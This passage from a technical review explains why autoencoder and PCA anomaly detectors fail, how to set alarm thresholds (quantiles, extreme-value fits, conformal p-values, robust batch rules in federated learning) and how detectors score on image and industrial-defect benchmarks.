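Neither linear network can separate the anomalies, because the one with two dimensions reconstructs everything well and the one with a single dimension reconstructs everything badly. This geometry is only approximate for nonlinear autoencoders, whose error can exceed the distance to the learned range.

### Is a small latent space enough?

Cai, Chen and Cheng argue in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* that a small enough latent space prevents copying. Bouman and Heskes accept this but deny that copying is the only problem. They used two latent dimensions in their digit test specifically to rule out copying, and the network still reconstructed the anomalies they had designed.

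The CMS Collaboration found the same with anomalies not built from the network's own outputs. Its autoencoder compressed eight measurements of a particle jet into six latent numbers. The normal jets came from simulated top quarks, and the anomalies were simulated "semivisible" jets, in which some of the particles are invisible dark matter. The AUC rose early in training, then fell to about 0.5 as the network became better at rebuilding the normal jets. Autoencoders with five, four, three and two latent dimensions gave consistent results.

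A smaller latent space can make detection worse. Yamaç and colleagues reproduced the digit autoencoder of Bouman and Heskes, which has a two-dimensional latent space, and used the other seven digits as anomalies. Its AUC was 0.866. Increasing the latent space to nine dimensions raised the AUC to 0.893 and the F1 from 0.693 to 0.780. The AUC of 0.866 also means that, despite the constructed anomaly, a network of this design still ranks most real anomalies correctly.

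The two sides' findings are compatible, because the few dimensions a bottleneck allows may still pass through or near the anomalies. Latent size alone therefore cannot ensure that a detector works.

### Inputs simpler than the training data

Autoencoders tend to miss anomalies that are simpler than the training data, a weakness that the CMS Collaboration calls complexity bias. Much of the error on a sharp photograph can come from fine detail that the latent space is too small to encode. Blurring removes that detail, so a blurred photograph can have a lower reconstruction error than a sharp one.

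Yamaç and colleagues measured this with a VAE trained on sharp photographs. They reported reconstruction quality in decibels, where 10 more decibels mean a tenfold lower mean squared error. The VAE scored 27.59 decibels on sharp video frames and 37.01 on the most strongly blurred ones, so the blurred frames had about one-ninth of the error. Across seven blur settings, the VAE's average AUC was 0.133, so it usually ranked the blurred image as more normal. Flagging low error instead of high error would not solve the problem, because it would fail on images with added noise, for which the VAE's AUC was 0.998.

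A plain autoencoder failed on the same photographs in a different way. It copied both sharp and blurred frames almost perfectly (63.04 and 62.72 decibels, respectively), and its average AUC for blur was 0.568. A smaller latent space should prevent this copying.

### Anomalies in the training data

All these failures can occur even when every training instance is normal. If some training instances are abnormal, training reduces their reconstruction errors too. Bouman and Heskes cite four studies in which autoencoders learned fairly easily to reconstruct anomalies in their training data.

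A single anomaly in the training data can determine which direction PCA keeps. Suppose that 100 normal points are spread evenly along the diagonal from (−5, −5) to (5, 5), and that the training data also contain the anomaly (50, −50). The squared distances from the mean add up to about 1,700 along the diagonal and almost 5,000 across it, so PCA with d = 1 keeps the direction across the diagonal. The anomaly then has a squared reconstruction error of zero, while the normal point (5, 5) has one of 50.

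Robust PCA limits this influence by splitting the data matrix into two parts, X = L + S. The rows of L lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and S is zero except in a few places. One version, called outlier pursuit, suits cases where whole instances may be abnormal. It minimises

‖L‖\* + λ Σ ‖sᵢ‖

The first term is the sum of L's singular values, which is small when L has few important directions. The second is the sum of the lengths of S's rows, one per instance, weighted by λ. In the example, with the centre fixed at the origin, leaving the anomaly in L adds its full length of 70.7 to the total. Moving it to S adds only 17.7 if λ = 0.25. Robust PCA therefore moves it to S, leaving only the diagonal in L, and would do so however far away the anomaly was.

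Robust PCA can still fail if the anomalies resemble each other. Seventeen copies of (50, −50) would add about 292 to the objective if placed in L and 301 if placed in S, so robust PCA would keep them in L as a genuine pattern. With a higher λ, fewer copies are enough, while a lower λ may move unusual normal instances to S. Robust PCA also does not remove the blind regions of a clean fit, so (300, 300) still has an error of zero.

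The CMS Collaboration suggests another approach for its own detector, retraining repeatedly on the instances with the lowest errors, but leaves it for future work. This approach relies on anomalies still having relatively high errors after the model has trained on them. PCA does not meet this condition in the example, where the first round would discard normal points and keep the anomaly.

### Restricting the latent space

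A memory module limits what the decoder can receive. The network stores a set of typical latent points during training, then replaces each new instance's latent point with a weighted mixture of the stored points most similar to it. The decoder should therefore reconstruct an anomaly as something resembling a normal instance, which produces a large error. If the stored points in the diagonal example represent positions between (−5, −5) and (5, 5), no mixture of them can produce (300, 300). But a mixture of points from two groups can still fall between the groups, so a memory module alone does not prevent join blindness.

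Gong and colleagues proposed this remedy for autoencoders in 2019. Bouman and Heskes object that it severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct anything and makes training considerably more complex. In benchmark tables compiled by Yamaç and colleagues, Gong and colleagues' method has an average AUC of 0.952 on handwritten digits, against 0.947 for a plain autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, its average AUC is 0.585, against 0.690 for the plain autoencoder. These figures show no consistent advantage, though they do not isolate the effect of the memory because the networks differed in other ways.

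The score can also include the distance between an instance's latent point and the normal ones. This catches (300, 300), whose latent coordinate is 424, while those of normal points stay within about 7 of zero. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations. This distance does not help with (1, 1, 0) in the two-axis example, because that point is closer to the centre than the normal point (2, 0, 0). A mixture of Gaussians can describe separate groups better, but Bouman and Heskes warn that anomalies can also lie close to normal data in the latent space, where no measure of distance or density will detect them.

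TOLL provides a rough test because it adds the length of the latent vector to both the training loss and the score. Yamaç and colleagues compared it with a plain autoencoder that had the same architecture and training settings. Average AUC was 0.984 with the latent term and 0.947 without it on handwritten digits, but the difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, at 0.696 against 0.690. On records of heart rhythms, F1 was slightly lower with the term, at 0.600 against 0.608. The operator also has to choose the latent term's weight.

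Ordinary training may not produce a latent space that suits such a score. In *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien (2025) therefore train the encoder together with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal points. At each step they fit the boundary to some of the latent points and penalise the encoder if the others fall outside it. They knew of no systematic study of whether joint training works better than separate training.

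### Raising the error outside the normal data

Yoon and colleagues' normalised autoencoder lowers the average reconstruction error on real instances and raises it on points that it generates. It generates them by repeatedly moving a set of starting points towards lower error, with some random noise, so that they collect in regions that the network reconstructs well. If the generated points end up distributed like the real instances, the network has no low-error regions away from the data.

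The CMS Collaboration found this hard to train. The loss is the difference between the two average errors, and once the error on real jets was near its minimum, the network kept reducing the loss by raising the error on generated points until both diverged. A modified loss prevented this, but after about 4,000 passes through the data the AUC for semivisible jets began to fall. The low-error region had spread beyond the normal data while the two average errors stayed equal, so an operator without examples of anomalies would not have known when to stop training.

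The Wasserstein version of the normalised autoencoder instead minimises the average distance needed to move the generated points onto the real ones. Points that collect away from the normal data increase this distance even if their average error matches that of the normal data. The CMS Collaboration reports that training was stable, that results were at least as good as those of the normalised autoencoder, and that discrimination was best where the distance was smallest. The method worked equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so a small latent space is not always necessary either.

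The main drawback is slower training. Calculating the distance took about 90 per cent of the time for each training batch, and training could take up to ten times as long as for the normalised autoencoder, though scoring new instances takes no longer than usual. The jets also had only eight features, and the distance is harder to estimate in more dimensions. With n samples in d dimensions, the error of the estimate shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/d), so halving it takes about 2⁸ = 256 times as many samples with eight dimensions and 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many for a 784-pixel image. The CMS Collaboration suggests a faster approximation, which averages distances along one-dimensional projections, but did not test it on larger inputs.

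Push-pull training, which Yamaç and colleagues propose as a remedy for join blindness, makes its own examples of what not to rebuild. It distorts a normal instance s into s̃ and passes s̃ through the network to get ŝ. Besides the ordinary reconstruction loss, the network pays a penalty of

‖ŝ − s‖ + max(0, α‖s̃ − s‖ − ‖ŝ − s̃‖)

The first term pulls the output towards the clean instance, as in a denoising autoencoder. The second pushes it away from the distorted instance by a margin that grows with the distortion. Suppose s is (1, 0, 0), s̃ is (1, 0.5, 0) and α = 1. A network that copies s̃ has a loss of 0.5 from each term, while one that restores s has zero loss. Yamaç and colleagues can then freeze this network and train a second one in its latent space with the same penalty, to remove abnormal directions that the first has kept.

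They tested the parts separately on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with nine latent dimensions and five random seeds:

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Denoising only | 0.895 | 0.783 |
| Push-pull | 0.897 | 0.792 |
| Push-pull with second network | 0.909 | 0.798 |
| The same with a sparsity penalty | 0.928 | 0.808 |

The AUC gain from push-pull alone is no larger than the variation between seeds. The second network helped most when the anomaly was the digit 1, which reconstruction error detects poorly. In a separate analysis at a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, the error in the image flagged 12 per cent of 1s, while the second network's error in the latent space flagged 58 per cent. Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to join blindness, since a 1 can lie among the combinations of 4s, 5s and 7s. A 1 is also a very simple shape, so complexity bias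 could also explain the result. The two errors together flagged only 13 per cent of 9s, perhaps because a 9 looks like a 4 or a 7.

Gains on standard benchmarks were more consistent. The figures below are AUCs, except those for the heart-rhythm records, which are F1 scores. Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in twenty broad classes.

| Data | Plain autoencoder | Push-pull | With second network | Best other method listed |
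|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.947 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.984 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.916 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.696 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.654 | 0.686 | 0.689 | 0.788 |
| Heart rhythms (F1) | 0.608 | 0.677 | 0.708 | 0.600 |

On CIFAR-100, methods that learn to recognise transformations of an image still perform much better. On the damaged photographs, push-pull training raised the average AUC from 0.504 to 0.929, with large gains for rain and underwater images even though the training distortions included neither. But reconstruction quality on clean frames fell from 63.04 to 43.42 decibels, which means the mean squared error rose about ninetyfold.

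The choice of distortions matters because the push guarantees a higher error only near the distorted examples the network trained on. Pinon and colleagues similarly object that synthetic anomalies used for training have to match the real ones, and nobody knows in advance what those look like. Yamaç and colleagues used different distortions for different datasets, such as pasted patches for digits and shuffled features for heart records. They also used validation data containing real anomalies to choose the margin α and which checkpoint of each network to keep. An operator with only normal instances could not make those choices this way, and might see smaller gains.

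## How is the alarm threshold set?

Someone has to decide how large a reconstruction error must be before the detector flags an instance. AUC does not help with this decision, because it depends only on how the scores rank. Suppose detector A scores 90 per cent of anomalies above every normal instance and the other 10 per cent below every normal instance, while detector B scores each anomaly above exactly 90 per cent of normal instances. Both have an AUC of 0.90. At a threshold that causes no false alarms, A catches 90 per cent of the anomalies and B catches none. To catch any anomalies with B, the operator must accept false alarms on 10 per cent of normal instances.

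A researcher can pick whichever threshold gives the best F1 on the labelled test data, but an operator has no such labels. (Studies of time series often raise the figure further through point adjustment, which counts a whole abnormal stretch as detected if the detector flags any moment in it.)

### Rare anomalies

The right threshold depends heavily on how common anomalies are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 items are abnormal, and the detector flags 99 per cent of abnormal items and 1 per cent of normal ones. It raises about 10 true alarms (0.99 × 10) and 100 false ones (0.01 × 9,990), so only 9 per cent of its flags are correct. Catching every anomaly would hardly change that share. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about half, and cutting the rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to about 91 per cent.

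The same detector does much better on a batch of 100 model updates with 30 from attackers. It would flag about 30 malicious updates and fewer than one honest update. When anomalies are rare, the operator has to set the threshold far out in the tail of the normal scores, where data is scarcest.

### Limits based on normal scores

The simplest rule is to score normal instances held out of training and set the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of their scores, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. With 1,000 held-out scores and α = 0.01, about ten lie above the threshold. This rule assumes that future normal instances come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but it assumes nothing about that distribution's shape.

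*FourStat* (2026), which presents an autoencoder for time series, describes a version of the quantile rule that uses scores from the training data. This is riskier than using held-out data because training has already reduced those errors. New normal instances tend to have larger errors, so more of them than intended will exceed the threshold. Even with held-out data, 1,000 scores are too few to estimate a threshold that only one normal instance in 10,000 should exceed.

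Another common rule sets the threshold at the mean of the normal scores plus a multiple of their standard deviation. *Federated Learning with Anomaly Detection via Gradient and Reconstruction Analysis* (Alsulaimawi, 2024) applies this rule to the length of clients' gradients, using the mean and standard deviation of updates considered benign. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean gives a false-alarm rate of 0.13 per cent if the scores follow a normal distribution, but 1.8 per cent if they follow an exponential distribution.

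PCA allows a limit based on theory. Jackson and Mudholkar derived the classical one in 1979 for quality control, assuming that the covariance matrix of the data is known. If the data are also normally distributed, *A Compressed PCA Subspace Method for Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2011) gives the squared reconstruction error as Σ λⱼZⱼ², where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the discarded directions and the Zⱼ are independent standard normal variables. The limit needs only three sums over those eigenvalues, θ₁ = Σ λⱼ, θ₂ = Σ λⱼ² and θ₃ = Σ λⱼ³. *Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) states it as:

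Q = θ₁ [1 − θ₂h₀(1 − h₀)/θ₁² + z√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁]^(1/h₀), where h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²)

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Suppose PCA discards ten directions, each with variance 1. Then all three sums are 10 and h₀ is 1/3. For α = 0.01, z is 2.326 and the limit is 23.24, close to the exact value of 23.21.

*Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) recommends an older approximation by Box over Jackson and Mudholkar's formula because the two agree only in special cases. Their disagreement does not show which is more accurate, and it can be small. If the discarded eigenvalues are 4, 4, 1 and 1, the exact 1 per cent limit is 39.1, while Jackson and Mudholkar's formula gives 40.2 and Box's gives 38.2.

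The assumption of normality matters more. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004), in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, used PCA residuals to detect anomalies in internet traffic, where three or four directions captured most of the variance across more than 40 links. Detectors of this kind used the 1979 limit, which assumes normal data, but *On Threshold Selection for Principal Component Based Network Anomaly Detection* attributes the difficulty of choosing their thresholds to real traffic not being normally distributed. Suppose PCA discards one direction with variance 1, and the operator wants one false alarm in 10,000. If the variation along that direction follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the limit for normal data produces about 41 false alarms in 10,000.

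### Fitting the tail

Extreme-value theory estimates thresholds beyond the range of the available data. It relies on a theorem that, under weak conditions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level t approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever distribution the scores themselves have. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, set t at the 98 per cent quantile, fit the distribution to the excesses, and compute the threshold for a chosen false-alarm probability q:

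z_q = t + (σ/γ) [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1]

Here n is the number of scores, N is the number above t, σ is the scale of the excesses and γ describes how heavy the tail is. With 1,000 scores, N is 20. If t = 5, σ = 1 and γ = 0.1, the threshold for q = 0.0001 is 12.0, even if no score was that high.

The threshold is sensitive to γ, which is hard to estimate from 20 values. The estimate's standard error would be about 0.25 here, and raising γ from 0.1 to 0.3 moves the threshold from 12.0 to 18.0. Lowering t would supply more values, but the Pareto approximation is less accurate closer to the bulk of the scores. *FourStat* also describes an alternative that divides the scores into blocks and fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest score in each.

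Siffer and colleagues tested their method on network captures containing scans for open ports. They monitored the share of connection requests in 50-millisecond windows, with q = 0.0001, and flagged every traffic flow in any window that exceeded the threshold. This caught 86 per cent of malicious flows and wrongly flagged just under 4 per cent of benign ones. The false-positive rate is far above q partly because q applies to windows, and when a window containing an attack is flagged, the benign flows in it are flagged too.

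### Conformal p-values

Conformal calibration turns any anomaly score into a p-value without assuming a distribution. The operator scores n normal instances that were not part of the training data. For a new instance, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags the instance if p ≤ α. If the new instance is normal and comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. With n = 999, p ≤ 0.01 means that the score ranks among the top ten of 1,000, which happens to a normal instance 1 per cent of the time. This is the quantile rule with a correction that makes it exact for small samples.

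Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, whereas an operator has just one. With 999 calibration scores and α = 0.01, the actual false-alarm rate lies between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent for 95 per cent of calibration sets. An operator's rate stays the same for as long as they use the same set. Bates and colleagues therefore construct more cautious p-values that are valid for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets, with δ chosen in advance. A detector that uses these p-values can miss more anomalies.

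Sharing a calibration set also makes the p-values depend on each other. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates, if the calibration scores are low, every new instance tends to get a smaller p-value. This dependence can mislead an operator who combines the p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomaly. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, raises a false alarm 20.5 per cent of the time in a test designed to do so 5 per cent of the time.

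The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure avoids this problem and also addresses the base-rate problem, because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. To keep this rate to at most 10 per cent among m items, the operator sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is no more than 0.1k/m, and flags the k items with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds for conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets.

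However, the procedure may need a lot of normal data. In the example with 10 anomalies among 10,000 items, suppose that the anomalies score higher than all the other items and all the calibration data. Each anomaly then has a p-value of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores, and the procedure flags all ten only if this is at most 0.1 × 10/10,000, or 0.0001. The operator therefore needs at least 9,999 calibration scores.

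### Testing what the detector has flagged

Some operators flag a fixed share of items, such as the 5 per cent with the largest errors. This rule raises alarms even when every item is normal. Tran, Nguyen and Vo (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation*, keep the rule but test each flagged item. In their motivating example, a hospital with few patient records supplements them with information from another hospital's data, and an autoencoder flags the 5 per cent of records it reconstructs worst.

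An ordinary test compares a flagged record with the unflagged ones as if someone had picked it in advance. But the detector picked it because it looked unusual, so even healthy patients' records get small p-values. Tran and colleagues instead calculate how large the difference would typically be among datasets in which the detector flags the same records. At a target of 5 per cent, their false-positive rate was 5.0 per cent over 120 repetitions and 5.2 per cent over 240, compared with 45 and 70 per cent for the ordinary test.

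The method assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that its covariance is known or can be estimated from independent data. Its null hypothesis is that the flagged record differs from the average of the unflagged ones only by noise, so a healthy patient with a legitimately unusual medical profile could still get a small p-value.

### Limits based on the batch

A server in federated learning may have few scores from normal updates at the current stage of training, so it can compare the updates with each other instead. Li and colleagues' detector does this by rejecting every update whose error exceeds the batch mean. If 70 honest updates have an error of 1 and 30 malicious ones have an error of 10, the mean is (70 + 300)/100 = 3.7, so the detector rejects all the malicious updates and no honest ones. The rule would also work with 70 malicious updates and 30 honest ones, because the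 mean of two tight groups always lies between them.

Even without an attacker, the rule rejects some updates unless all the errors are equal. If 50 of 100 honest updates have an error of 0.9 and the other 50 have an error of 1.1, the mean is 1 and the server rejects the 50 updates above it. If a malicious update with an error of 10 replaces one of the updates at 0.9, the mean rises only to 1.09, so the server rejects the malicious update but still rejects the 50 honest updates at 1.1.

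A single extreme score can also raise the mean enough to hide other anomalies. Suppose 70 honest updates have an error of 1, 29 malicious ones have 2, and one malicious update has 100. The mean is (70 + 58 + 100)/100 = 2.28, so 29 of the 30 malicious updates pass. Statisticians call this masking. Adding standard deviations to the batch mean makes the problem worse, because anomalies inflate the standard deviation too. In the first example, with 30 updates at 10, the mean plus two standard deviations is 11.9, so the server accepts every malicious update.

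The median is harder to move, but it cannot serve as the threshold itself, because half the batch normally lies above it. A better rule also measures the typical spread. PQC's *MAD-Based Robust Scores*, a page of software documentation, gives the usual formula:

z = 0.6745 (score − median) / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the scores from their median. The constant makes z comparable to a number of standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed. The table uses a cut-off of z = 3 for the three main examples. Half of the scores "near 1" are now 0.95 and half are 1.05, which leaves the means unchanged. If they were all exactly 1, MAD would be zero and z would be undefined.

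| Scores in the batch | Mean | Flagged above the mean | Median and MAD cut-off | Flagged above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 honest near 1, 30 malicious at 10 | 3.7 | 30 malicious | 1.49 | 30 malicious |
| 50 honest at 0.9, 50 honest at 1.1 | 1.0 | 50 honest | 1.44 | None |
| 70 honest near 1, 29 malicious at 2, 1 at 100 | 2.28 | 1 malicious | 1.49 | 30 malicious |

This rule assumes that most of the batch is normal. If 50 attackers score 10, the median falls halfway between the two groups, the MAD grows to about 4.5, and nothing is flagged. A cut-off at the batch mean would still separate them. Another robust rule sets the cut-off at the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, but it fails once a quarter of the batch is malicious. If 30 attackers score 10, the upper quartile is 10, so the cut-off is well above every score.

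*FREPD* (2021), a later federated defence that also uses a VAE, calls the batch-mean threshold naive and warns that it may classify updates poorly. It assumes that every client is honest for the first five rounds, fits a probability distribution to their reconstruction errors, and rejects later updates whose errors are improbable under that distribution. But updates must also pass the batch-mean cut-off, so *FREPD* can still reject honest updates when there is no attack.

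### When normal data drift

A fixed threshold stops giving the intended false-alarm rate when normal scores change. Suppose normal scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that a threshold of 4.6 gives 1 per cent false alarms. If the mean rises to 1.5, the rate becomes 4.6 per cent. The proportional increase is larger for a higher threshold. At 9.2, the rate rises from 0.01 to 0.22 per cent, more than twentyfold. If normal scores fall instead, false alarms become rarer, but more anomalies stay below the threshold.

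Drift makes both held-out quantiles and conformal p-values less reliable, because old calibration scores no longer represent new normal instances. The PCA limit fails when normal data start to vary along directions that PCA discarded, because the old eigenvalues understate the new residuals. In *FREPD*, a distribution fitted to the first five rounds may not suit later rounds, because honest updates shrink as the model converges.

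Siffer and colleagues adapt their method to drifting data by subtracting a moving average of recent unflagged values from each new value and applying the extreme-value threshold to the difference. On satellite measurements of a magnetic field, the threshold followed the signal but stayed too high after about 8,000 minutes. Most peaks had pointed upwards until then, and the method kept using them to set the threshold after most peaks began to point downwards. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks. The moving average also excludes flagged values, so if a sudden, permanent jump leaves normal values above the threshold, the detector will flag them indefinitely.

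Batch rules adapt at once to a change that affects every item equally. If all the errors double, so do the mean, the median and MAD, and the server flags the same updates as before. Batch rules do not adapt if the change affects only some honest clients, because those clients then stand out from the rest of the batch.

Regular recalibration handles gradual drift, but it also lets an attacker move the threshold. Siffer and colleagues exclude flagged values from later fits, but values just below the alarm threshold still count as peaks and can raise it. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied attackers who instead tamper with the training data of a PCA-based network anomaly detector so that it misses their later attacks.

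## How well does it flag abnormal images?

In 2015, An and Cho compared four reconstruction methods on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They treated one digit at a time as the anomaly and trained a VAE, a denoising autoencoder, PCA and kernel PCA on the other nine together. They scored images by reconstruction probability for the VAE and by reconstruction error for the other three methods. The table gives the AUC for four of the digits and the average over all ten.

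| Held-out digit | VAE | Autoencoder | PCA | Kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.874 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| 0 | 0.917 | 0.825 | 0.785 | 0.694 |
| 9 | 0.545 | 0.548 | 0.410 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.135 | 0.205 | 0.231 |
| Average of all ten | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.588 | 0.587 |

The VAE had the highest AUC for eight of the ten digits. It used both a different network and a different anomaly score from the other methods, so the comparison does not show which of the two helped.

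An AUC of 0.136 is far worse than guessing. Given a random 1 and a random normal digit, the VAE rates the 1 as more abnormal only 13.6 per cent of the time. Its scores separate 1s from other digits, but they rank 1s as more normal than the digits it trained on. As with the blurred photographs, reversing the scores would not solve the problem, because it would raise the AUC for 1s to 0.864 but lower the AUC for 2s to 0.079.

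An and Cho attribute this to the shape of a 1, a single vertical stroke that also appears in many other digits, such as in the middle of a 4 or on the right of a 7. The VAE can therefore learn to draw a 1 without ever seeing one. When 1s were among the normal digits, they had the highest reconstruction probabilities. The score seems to have depended more on how simple a digit was than on whether it was in the training data, which is the complexity bias described earlier. The VAE also did poorly on 7s and 9s, which consist largely of the same stroke, although it flagged some 7s with an extra horizontal bar. PCA also ranked 1s backwards, so the problem is not specific to neural networks.

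The F1 scores from this experiment do not fit the test set that An and Cho describe. That set should contain about 10,800 normal images and 6,000 anomalies. Flagging every image would then give an F1 of 0.53, but they report 0.205 for the digit 1. They also report an average precision (the mean precision over all levels of recall) of 0.063, but even the worst possible ranking would give about 0.20. Both figures would make sense if only about a tenth of the test images were anomalies. The AUCs do not depend on the proportion of anomalies.

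On network traffic, the VAE had the highest AUC in six of eight comparisons. The autoencoder beat it by 0.002 on probing attacks, and PCA beat it on denial-of-service attacks under the wider definition of normal, with an AUC of 0.785 against the VAE's 0.744.

Abnormal digits are easier to flag when the normal data are less varied. The plain autoencoder in Yamaç and colleagues' tables, which learned only one normal digit at a time, had an average AUC of 0.947. The networks differ, but a decoder trained to reconstruct nine digits learns more of the parts from which it could build the tenth. Abnormal photographs are difficult to flag even with one normal class. In the same tables, a VAE has an average AUC of 0.583 on CIFAR-10, not much better than guessing.

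### Industrial defects

Factories need to find scratches, dents and contamination on products that otherwise look alike. The standard benchmark for this is MVTec AD. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), a survey, describes it as 5,354 high-resolution images of five textures and ten kinds of object, with 73 types of defect. Detectors train on 3,629 defect-free images. The test set has another 467 defect-free images and 1,258 with defects, each with a mask showing which pixels are abnormal.

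Autoencoders that rebuild pixels have two weaknesses on this task. They may rebuild a defect correctly if it resembles normal parts of the product, as Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*. They can also make large errors on normal detail. Suppose a row of pixels across the edge of a metal part has brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, and the decoder draws the edge one pixel too far to the right, as 0, 0, 0, 1. The squared error in that row is 1. A faint scratch that changes one pixel by 0.2 adds only 0.04, even if the decoder removes it completely.

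Later methods therefore compare features instead of pixels. An encoder already trained on a large, general collection of images converts each small patch of an image into a vector, called its feature. Features describe texture and shape, so a slightly misplaced edge changes them less than it changes the pixels.

Some of these methods do not use reconstruction. PatchCore stores the features of normal patches and scores a new patch by comparing its features with the stored ones. It has no decoder, so it cannot accidentally reproduce a defect. Guo and colleagues object that such methods have to store and search nearly all the training features, which takes a lot of memory and computation for large datasets.

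Feature reconstruction replaces the stored features with a decoder. In Guo and colleagues' detector, Dinomaly2, the pretrained encoder supplies features from eight of its layers. Dinomaly2 adds these together, passes the sum through a small network called the bottleneck, and trains a decoder to rebuild the features from the result, using normal images only. To score a new image, it compares the original feature f of each patch with the rebuilt feature f̂:

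score = 1 − (f · f̂) / (‖f‖ ‖f̂‖)

The score is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The image's overall score is the average over the highest-scoring 1 per cent of its area, so thousands of normal patches do not hide a small defect.

Rebuilding features does not prevent the failures described earlier, because a decoder can learn to copy features too. The risk is greater when one network has to learn many products, and Guo and colleagues call the result over-generalisation. They restrain the decoder in several ways:

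- During training, the bottleneck sets a random 20 or 40 per cent of its values to zero. The decoder has to restore normal features from damaged ones, as in a denoising autoencoder, but nobody has to design the damage.
- The attention mechanism, through which the decoder combines information from different patches, spreads over the whole image. Ordinary attention tends to concentrate on the patch under reconstruction, which makes copying easy.
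- The decoder has to match the sum of each group of four layers, not every layer separately, and training puts little weight on patches that it already rebuilds well. This leaves it freer to go wrong on unfamiliar input.
- Dinomaly2 subtracts a vector describing the whole image from the feature of every patch. A car is normal on a motorway but abnormal on a pedestrian path, and after the subtraction the same car has different features in the two scenes.

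A single Dinomaly2 network trained on all fifteen MVTec AD categories reached an average AUC of 0.999. Apart from its own predecessor, Dinomaly, which reached 0.996, the best earlier result listed for one network covering every category was 0.986. Reverse distillation, an older feature-reconstruction method designed for one category at a time, reached 0.946 when trained on all of them. Dinomaly2's results on other datasets vary more:

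| Dataset | Images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | Factory products and textures | 0.999 |
| VisA | More complex factory products | 0.993 |
| Real-IAD | Products from five camera angles | 0.921 |
| Uni-Medical | Brain, liver and retina scans | 0.867 |
| Drone-Anomaly | Aerial surveillance | 0.848 |
| MIAD | Outdoor equipment | 0.845 |
| ApoCell | Microscope images of dying cells | 0.832 |

The method is nearly perfect where the camera, lighting and position of the object are under control, and considerably weaker elsewhere.

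These AUCs are averages over categories, which can hide a problem for a factory that wants to use one threshold for all its products. Suppose normal screws score 0.1 and defective ones 0.2, while normal carpets score 0.3 and defective ones 0.4. The AUC is 1 within each category. If the images are pooled, with equal numbers of each type, the AUC falls to 0.75, because a quarter of the pairs of defective and normal images consist of a defective screw and a normal carpet, and the carpet scores higher. Guo and colleagues therefore propose testing detectors with a single threshold across mixed categories.

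Outlining a defect is also harder than detecting it. On MVTec AD, Dinomaly2 had a pixel-level AUC of 0.986 but an average precision of 0.703, because most pixels are normal even in a defective image.

### Harder industrial images

By 2025 the leading methods did so well on MVTec AD that their scores no longer showed which was best. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) note in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that the best detectors on MVTec AD and VisA often differed by less than one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Their replacement dataset has more than 8,000 images in eight scenarios, including transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects, and products whose normal appearance varies a lot. On this dataset, the best existing methods scored below 60 per cent on AU-PRO, which measures how much of each defective region a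 detector marks, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates.

MVTec keeps the correct answers for part of the test set private and scores submissions on its own server, so researchers cannot choose a threshold by looking at those labels. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes the VAND 3.0 Challenge, a 2025 competition based on this part of the test set. Entrants could submit only twice a week and had to train on normal images alone. Entries were scored by pixel-level F1, first under the lighting used in training and then under a mixture of familiar and new lighting.

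| Method | Familiar lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| ISVL (first place) | 0.538 | 0.514 |
| RoBiS (second place) | 0.510 | 0.465 |
| SuperAD (fourth place) | 0.478 | 0.432 |
| MSFlow (older) | 0.218 | 0.090 |
| Reverse distillation (older) | 0.181 | 0.167 |
| PatchCore (older) | 0.037 | 0.034 |

The winner more than doubled the best older result, but with an F1 of 0.538, it still missed or wrongly marked many pixels. New lighting cut MSFlow's score by more than half but affected reverse distillation much less.

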